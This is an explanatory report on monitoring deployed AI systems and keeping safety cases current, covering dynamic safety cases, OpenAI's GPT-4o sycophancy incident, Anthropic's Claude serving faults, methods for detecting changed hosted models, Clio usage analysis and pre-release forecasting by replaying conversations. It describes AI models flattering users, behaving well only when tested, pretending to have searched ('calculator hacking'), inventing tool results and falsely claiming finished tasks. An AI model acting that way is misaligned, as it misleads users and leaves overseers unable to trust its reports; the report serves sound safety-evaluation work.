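In the warehouse, this check would show if a claim about the camera system's miss rate had no indicator. It would not reveal that sunlight affects both the cameras and the scanner, because every number would still match a claim. For now, the definition also leaves out changes to the barriers themselves, such as replacing one with another.

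### Software that revises confidence in a claim

A long series of good test results can hide new failures, just as Waymo's long record could hide a bad update. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives the example of software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. If it then missed ten cones in a row, the combined rate would fall only to 95.3%, even though something had clearly gone wrong.

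Their method reacts faster. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. Software examines video in windows of ten frames and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones near the car. Windows without violations gradually reduce uncertainty and strengthen belief, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. In simulated drives, confidence in the claim dropped when the detector missed cones and then slowly recovered.

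The penalty is useful for an early warning, but the resulting belief is not an ordinary probability, so a belief of 0.8 does not mean that the claim has an 80% chance of being true. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, although the same badly placed cones may appear in several of them. The simulator supplied the position of every cone, whereas a car on the road would need another way to identify what its detector had missed.

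Abeywickrama and colleagues propose giving each claim in a safety case a minimum confidence, such as 95%. If confidence falls below that minimum, software reopens the claim and marks its evidence as missing. Each claim also has an estimate of how much new evidence would cost, which helps engineers decide what to redo first.

### Proposals for general-purpose AI

These methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which has no single task and no complete list of ways to fail. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for the most capable models have focused too narrowly on the decision to release them. Developers test a finished model, find no dangerous behaviour and conclude that it is safe. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and testing is only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins and colleagues sketch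 a safety case that covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each danger, they make separate arguments about development, deployment and the period afterwards.

Developers' commitments to update safety cases after deployment can be vague. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind states that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this but asks what would make an update necessary. Developers would answer that question by specifying an indicator and the threshold at which it triggers an update.

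*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, by Cârlan and colleagues (2024), proposes a management system that would revise a safety case partly automatically. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the system as linking claims to live metrics through safety performance indicators and "checkable safety arguments". Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot complete any of 20 hacking tasks, and a new software tool then enables it to complete one. Such a system should flag the claim as false, and also flag any wider claim that rests on it, before a manager relies on the old case.

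*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a pattern for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer has to show that it can control and reverse the update, that the new version does no worse on safety tests, and that the indicators stay within limits fixed in advance. A company whose product depends on another firm's model may struggle to show this, because the supplier can change the model without notice.

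In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI-26 conference, Xiaofei Zhao proposed building such checks into the software that assembles and releases AI systems. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record of the property tested, the metric, the value, the conditions and the evidence, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file. Software combines the records of the parts into records for the whole system and blocks a release if those records break the developer's safety policy.

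The paper describes a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its developer has 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 95% and adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 80%, so the software calculates a weighted average of 92%. The software accepts a score for how well the chatbot finds documents only if another record shows that training finished properly. Once the chatbot is in use, an automatic fact-checker examines a sample of 1,000 answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. Engineers get an alert if the error rate exceeds 3%, and the software restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%.

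Both automatic steps have weaknesses. The 92% describes the documents, and it predicts the quality of the chatbot's sources only if people's questions draw on old and new documents in proportion to their numbers. If half the questions concern the new documents, the figure is 87.5%. Xiaofei Zhao suggests that errors probably rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents covered poorly. The previous version would probably cover those topics no better, so restoring it would not fix the cause.

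Most of this work is still at the stage of prototypes and worked examples.

| Work | What exists | What it has been applied to |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* | Fleet monitoring | BMW customers' cars |
| Denney and Pai | Prototype that displays live readings beside the claims they affect | Illustrative figures for a taxiing aircraft |
| Herd and Heinemann | Rule for updating confidence | Simulated roadworks |
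| Abeywickrama and colleagues | Software that rewrites an argument when design checks change; monitoring in use is still a plan | Illustrative nuclear inspection robot |
| Cârlan and colleagues | Proposed management system | Template safety case about hacking |
| Xiaofei Zhao | Prototype that blocks releases | Illustrative chatbot, with no results from real use |

### Objections and replies

Engineers can attach indicators only to hazards they have thought of. Waymo's crash statistics, for example, could not reveal that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Ratiu and colleagues accept that no set of indicators may be sufficient for a complex system in an open world, so they propose eight ways to monitor the indicators themselves. One check looks for accidents that no lower-level indicator predicted, which would mean that engineers had overlooked something. Another looks for breaches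 that continue after a supposed repair, as NHTSA suspects happened with the school buses. These checks would help a company learn from near misses and minor damage, but they would come too late for anyone hurt in the first serious accident of a new kind.

A company could also choose thresholds that it expects to meet. UL 4600 does not prevent this, since it sets no pass marks or acceptable levels of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. But a threshold must fit the rest of the safety case. If the warehouse company raised its limit from 8 emergency stops to 16, the camera system could miss 2 people in 1,000, and any reviewer could show with one multiplication that the case no longer supported a limit of one collision per million encounters.

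The company could still choose a lenient top-level target. In aviation, regulations and approval processes generally determine how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that the most capable AI models have no comparable standards. For these models, a reviewer can check whether the thresholds agree with one another, but has little basis for judging whether they are strict enough.

A different problem is that automatic updating can keep the numbers current after the reasoning behind them has failed. The warehouse company's software could recalculate the collision rate every week and keep multiplying the two failure rates long after sunlight had begun to affect both devices. Herd and Heinemann's rule restores confidence after enough good readings, even if nobody has found the cause of the bad ones.

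A sensible safeguard lets software withdraw a claim or restrict a system by itself, but requires a person to approve a revised argument before anyone relies on it. Abeywickrama and colleagues would reserve manual work for high-stakes claims, and Xiaofei Zhao would require signed expert reviews for qualities that are hard to measure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a safety case show what each claim depends on, instead of giving a single verdict of safe or unsafe. It also notes that researchers have not yet developed sound rules for how new evidence should change a claim.

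Rare catastrophes are the hardest case because they may give no early readings. Supporters of indicators reply that engineers can measure the barriers that keep ordinary faults from becoming disasters. This works well for the taxiing aircraft, whose barriers operators can observe during routine use. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may doubt exact probabilities for very rare events, and regard the ratio of current to approved risk as a partial answer. But the ratio is reliable only if the model of how an accident happens is accurate.

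Developers have no such model for every way in which a general-purpose AI system might help someone build a biological weapon, and an absence of incidents would not reassure them much. They can still run deliberate tests, for instance by asking skilled testers to attack the system's safeguards every month and withdrawing a claim if the testers succeed too quickly. Herd and Heinemann suggest updating such infrequent indicators at scheduled reassessments and increasing the uncertainty as the last result ages. Developers can use these tests to detect that a known safeguard has weakened, but not to estimate how often a catastrophe will occur. A deceptively aligned model might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, so its results could stay good until a catastrophe happened.

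## Two chatbot failures that release tests missed

A chatbot can pass its tests and then behave badly in use without being deceptive. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released changes that made a chatbot worse, although their automated tests had shown no problems. OpenAI's users rated the worse version more highly, while Anthropic's users complained about real faults that the company's tests had not detected.

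### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account from 2 May, explains how the company updates such a model. The model first learns to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

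The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of honesty or their interests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

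Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of users on the old one. If users are assigned at random, a difference in ratings must come from the model or from chance, so an A/B test provides strong evidence about what it measures. OpenAI's test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

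Some of the experts who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and the experts' vague unease, and they released the update. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

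| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Release begins |
| Friday 25 April | Release reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Return to the earlier version begins and takes about 24 hours |

The first account attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second attributes it to the combination of changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, so that signal's part in the failure is plausible but unproven.

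### Why a rating stops being independent evidence

An invented example shows how training on ratings can spoil them as a measure of quality. Suppose people ask a chatbot about business plans with serious flaws. A candid answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of those who rate it, and a flattering answer from 80%. At first the chatbot is candid 80% of the time:

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 80% = 64%.

The developer then trains it to earn more approval, and it learns to flatter in 70% of its answers:

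0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 80% = 74%.

Approval has risen by ten points, while the share of candid answers has fallen from 80% to 30%.

A rise in approval is evidence of better answers only if approval is more likely to rise when answers improve than when they do not. This is often a fair assumption before a model is trained on the ratings, since most people dislike wrong or useless answers. Training on the ratings makes approval likely to rise whether or not answers improve, because the model can learn any behavior that gets a thumbs-up. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers.

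OpenAI's A/B test therefore repeated part of the training objective. It was good evidence that the training had produced answers people approved of, but poor evidence that those answers were better for them. Testing the model on new users would not have solved this, because new users enjoy flattery too. The developer needs a measurement that does not depend on approval, such as whether the model identifies the flaws that experts have already recorded in a set of plans.

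Ratings can still help engineers find problems. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and someone can read the conversation to find out what. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret, which a short A/B test would miss. But if OpenAI also trains on long-term satisfaction, that measure will become weaker evidence of whether the training worked.

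After withdrawing the update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned to test some updates with volunteers before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be small.

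Giving testers more influence is sensible, since their unease was the only result before release that suggested a problem. How much weight it deserves depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, and OpenAI gave no figure for that. If testers object to half of all updates, an objection to any one update is weak evidence of a problem.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

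According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, faults in software outside the model lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Servers use the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), pick one at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. Anthropic runs Claude this way on three makes of chip. Customers reach the model through Anthropic's own products and API (the interface through which other software sends requests), or through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

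| Fault | Models | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Servers could discard the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

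The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

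These percentages understate how many people were affected. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server if each had been routed independently. But routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones probably would too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

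A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused the fault that made unlikely tokens probable. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault took longest to understand. To avoid nonsense, Claude's servers consider only the most probable tokens. Finding them takes time because the calculation is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method. This method should have made mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for some models and workloads it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. In December 2024 engineers had noticed that this token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround, which had also been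 hiding the flaw in the approximate method. Whether the error appeared depended on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

None of these faults required a change to Claude's weights. A customer whose log recorded only "Claude Sonnet 4" would have seen the same name before, during and after the faults. This is a practical reason for Srivastava's proposal to attach evidence to the whole configured system, not just the model. For a hosted model, that system includes the chips, the routing and the code that picks each token, most of which a customer cannot see.

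### Why complaints worked better than tests

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety tests and performance metrics. Engineers also try it by hand and release it to a small group first. The company gives two main reasons why these checks missed the problem: Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change the final score, and the tests were too noisy to reveal a small decline.

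A rough calculation shows why a benchmark would probably miss the second problem. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server, and that this happens to 0.8% of requests. The overall score then falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. To detect the decline reliably, engineers would need to ask nearly a million questions before the change and as many after it. Even then, they would find it only if the test requests went through the same routing as customers' requests. For this reason, Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

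Users began to report poor answers in early August. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough that the company began investigating. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another.

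Specific examples helped more than the number of complaints. Anthropic says that reports of particular changes, unexpected behaviour and patterns across different uses helped it separate the faults. It reversed the token-selection change for Opus 3 after noticing complaints that matched the fault it had already found in Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, before the routing fix had finished rolling out to Bedrock.

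The work was slowed by Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A complaint on social media that Claude had "got worse" gave engineers almost nothing to reproduce, while the conversation that would have shown the fault might be in a log they could not open. The restriction protects millions of people who never agreed to let an engineer read their messages, and loosening it for every suspected fault would do more harm than good. Anthropic instead encourages users to submit bad answers through a command or the thumbs-down button, and has promised tools for investigating such reports without weakening privacy. Methods that analyse conversations in bulk while hiding individual users could also help.

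User complaints were better evidence here than user approval had been at OpenAI because the faults arose after training, in software that nobody had tuned to please users. A sudden increase in reports of Thai characters strongly suggests that something has broken. Anthropic still had to count misrouted requests in its own records to find out how many answers were affected.

### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

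Customers have reason to detect such changes themselves, but identical requests can produce different answers even when nothing has changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests are being processed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), researchers sent the same 100 requests to four providers in five sessions on each of two days. For DeepSeek's model, the median agreement between sessions on the same day was 88%, and agreement between days was no lower. An alarm that went off whenever an answer changed would therefore produce many false alarms.

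Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by comparing many answers at once. Their test takes one sample of answers from a reference, such as the weights a developer has published, and another from the hosted service. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). The distance between the two sources is

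average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them.

If two answers from the reference match in 12 places on average, and the service behaves identically, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If the service's answers match one another in 16 places but match the reference's answers in only 10, the distance is 12 + 16 − (2 × 10) = 8. The researchers then compare the reference with itself many times to see how large a distance can arise by chance.

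In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. These alterations included quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints offering versions of Meta's Llama. An endpoint is one company's service for one model. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by as much as an entirely different model would. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

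However, a difference does not always mean that the model has become worse. The distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming problems. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that the test had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantization in smaller models, and that it could produce large distances between unaltered copies of the same model running on different software.

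*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor models, using the probabilities that some services return, as logarithms, for the most likely tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from one day with those from the next. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

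The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, most for several months, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Nobody outside the providers can confirm the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers found no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate for those endpoints could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, half the average for all providers. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, supplied them.

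Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a score. If the scores differ by *g*, the leading token has the probability

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With an exact tie, each token has a probability of 50%. Suppose a small change to the model breaks the tie by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises to only 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the other token practically vanishes.

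A customer can then check five such prompts with three requests each. If nothing has changed, the chance that all three replies match is 1 in 4 for one prompt and about 1 in 1,000 for all five. The researchers used this method on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

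These methods detect changes, but a customer may also want to know which model is answering. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give similar answers, but each also has unusual ones that it repeats. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials. In October 2026 Parikh tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was really Gemma 4 and gave that name when asked, one matched the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

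However, 22 of the 96 endpoints, including those four, gave answers that differed significantly from other providers' versions of the same model. Nineteen endpoints charged for more input than others did for the same message, possibly because the provider had added hidden instructions, which may explain some of the differences. A study that Parikh cites found that, with such instructions, the test by Gao and colleagues rejected genuine models 67% of the time. These rejections are false alarms if the claim is only that the provider is serving the right model. But a customer who tested the model without those instructions has evidence about a different system.

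*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, similarly concludes that a reseller can provide the genuine model and still give worse answers by using the wrong settings or cutting off part of the input. Claude would also have passed a check that the model was genuine throughout August 2025.

Outside monitoring would probably have missed the early routing fault as well. At a rate of 0.8%, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and sticky routing might have kept it on the right servers the whole time. The provider is in a better position because it has the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed a check that runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers as the live system. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, so a faulty sampler is easy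 to notice. In their experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect severe quantization almost perfectly. Outsiders can run this check only on models with public weights.

### Whether the fixes held in 2026

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces the complaints to three changes to the product.

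| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort after tests had shown that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. It told users about the change, but many of them preferred to wait for better answers. The bug came from a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments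 then made the bug hard for staff to reproduce.

Weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the instruction to write less. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction.

The repairs to the servers appear to have held. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that neither the API nor the model's weights were affected, and Anthropic writes that it could immediately confirm that the API was unaffected. The wider weakness remained, as the early complaints again looked like normal variation, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The new failures arose in the software around the model, so neither better monitoring of the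 servers nor a customer monitoring the API with the methods of Chauvin and colleagues would have detected them. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the same version as the public, to test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later, much milder failure, in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar. Staff then checked its verbal habits and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT. The habit did not seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

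The first clue came from operational data on the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Staff found the explanation in development data, by comparing answers from training. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training material.

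This episode shows that training with a reward signal could still give a model a habit nobody intended, and that the release tests did not stop it. It is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy worked, because it concerns a different habit. A test for flattery would not count mentions of goblins, and nobody had a reason to count them until people noticed the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When staff tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they saw the habit at once, and the company had to add an instruction to avoid it.

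## Conversation logs as a record of use and a source of tests

People can use a chatbot in ways its developers did not expect, and only a usage log can show how far actual use departs from the intended-use record. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, while programming made up a relatively small share. A company that had tested such a product mainly on mathematics and code would have had little evidence of how it performed in most conversations.

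The study covered 1.5 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to OpenAI. That is too many for a team to read, and many users would object to people reading their conversations. The researchers used an automated system to classify the messages, as Anthropic had done with Claude's conversations a year earlier.

### How Clio summarises conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's software for turning conversations into descriptions of common uses. Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her write to her landlord, Mr Harris, about mould in her flat in Leeds. The table shows what the software does with her conversation at each step.

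| Step | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract features | Claude states the request in at most two sentences, without names or other identifying details; software also records facts such as the number of turns | "The user asked for help with a letter to a landlord about mould" |
| Group | Software converts each summary into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers | The summary joins others about letters to landlords |
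| Apply a minimum size | Software discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts | The group has 400 accounts and stays |
| Describe | Claude reads sample summaries from the group, and similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and description | "Write complaints to landlords about repairs" |
| Check privacy | A model removes any group whose description contains private information | The description has no names or places, so the group stays |
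| Arrange | Claude sorts the groups under broader headings | "Help with housing problems" |

Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include a description that points to a business with 15 employees. They used a language model to check 5,000 conversations, and it found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. They also tested the model on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly.

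These are measurements, and Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. This minimum protects people less if an attacker can open enough accounts to fill a group around one person's conversation. The minimum also hides rare uses. In a sample of a million conversations, it would remove any use rarer than one in 20,000, even if the software grouped every conversation correctly.

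To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. Claude was evasive when it wrote about these subjects, so poor test material may partly explain the lower figure.

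In both tests, Clio chose from a list of the correct subjects, so the results are good evidence that it can sort conversations into known categories but weaker evidence that it would discover unexpected uses. When Clio created its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with technology problems. People also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

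### What usage logs have revealed

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in a million Claude conversations from October 2024, at over 10%. Smaller groups of users asked Claude to interpret dreams or run fantasy games. Programming was a leading use of Claude but a minor use of ChatGPT, so a usage log from one product is weak evidence about how people use another. However, the two studies covered different periods and used different categories.

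When Anthropic looks for abuse, it runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but by looking at them together, staff found a coordinated network, which the company removed.

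Clio can also reveal weaknesses in a safeguard. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs meant to flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often the classifiers flagged them with Claude's rating of how worrying they were. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job application advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

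Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise AI agents. Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, but they can turn this off. New users allowed it to act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. A safety case that assumed a person approved every action would be wrong for those sessions.

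Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work between one user message and the next stop. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a reasonable way to supervise an agent, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

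The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Tracking only the median would have missed this growth in unsupervised work.

Anthropic knows less about agents that other companies build with Claude. It studied 998,481 individual tool calls, in which an agent uses other software. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls from the same run or tell whether a financial trade was real. Several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security tests.

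### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Usage logs can also supply test questions. In December 2025 OpenAI described production evaluations, in which a new model answers messages from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the method further and checked its predictions against real use.

The researchers take random conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, the grader, uses fixed instructions to check each reply for known kinds. If the grader finds a certain kind in 20 of 100,000 replies, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the new model is in use, they apply the same grader to real conversations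 and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, after software had removed identifying details. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as help with violent crime. Others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

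One example is "calculator hacking", which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI learned of this only after release, but the audit would have found it beforehand if the company had replayed conversations with GPT-5.1. This example shows that the audit can detect a fairly common new behaviour, but not how many others it would miss.

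The audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. If a new kind had occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies, the sample would have contained 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The result is good evidence against any new misbehaviour that common if, as Williams and colleagues assumed, the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times.

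### How well the forecasts matched real use

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the best and the worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
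| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. It predicted a fall that would have led a manager who relied on it to think the problem was nearly solved, but the rate tripled.

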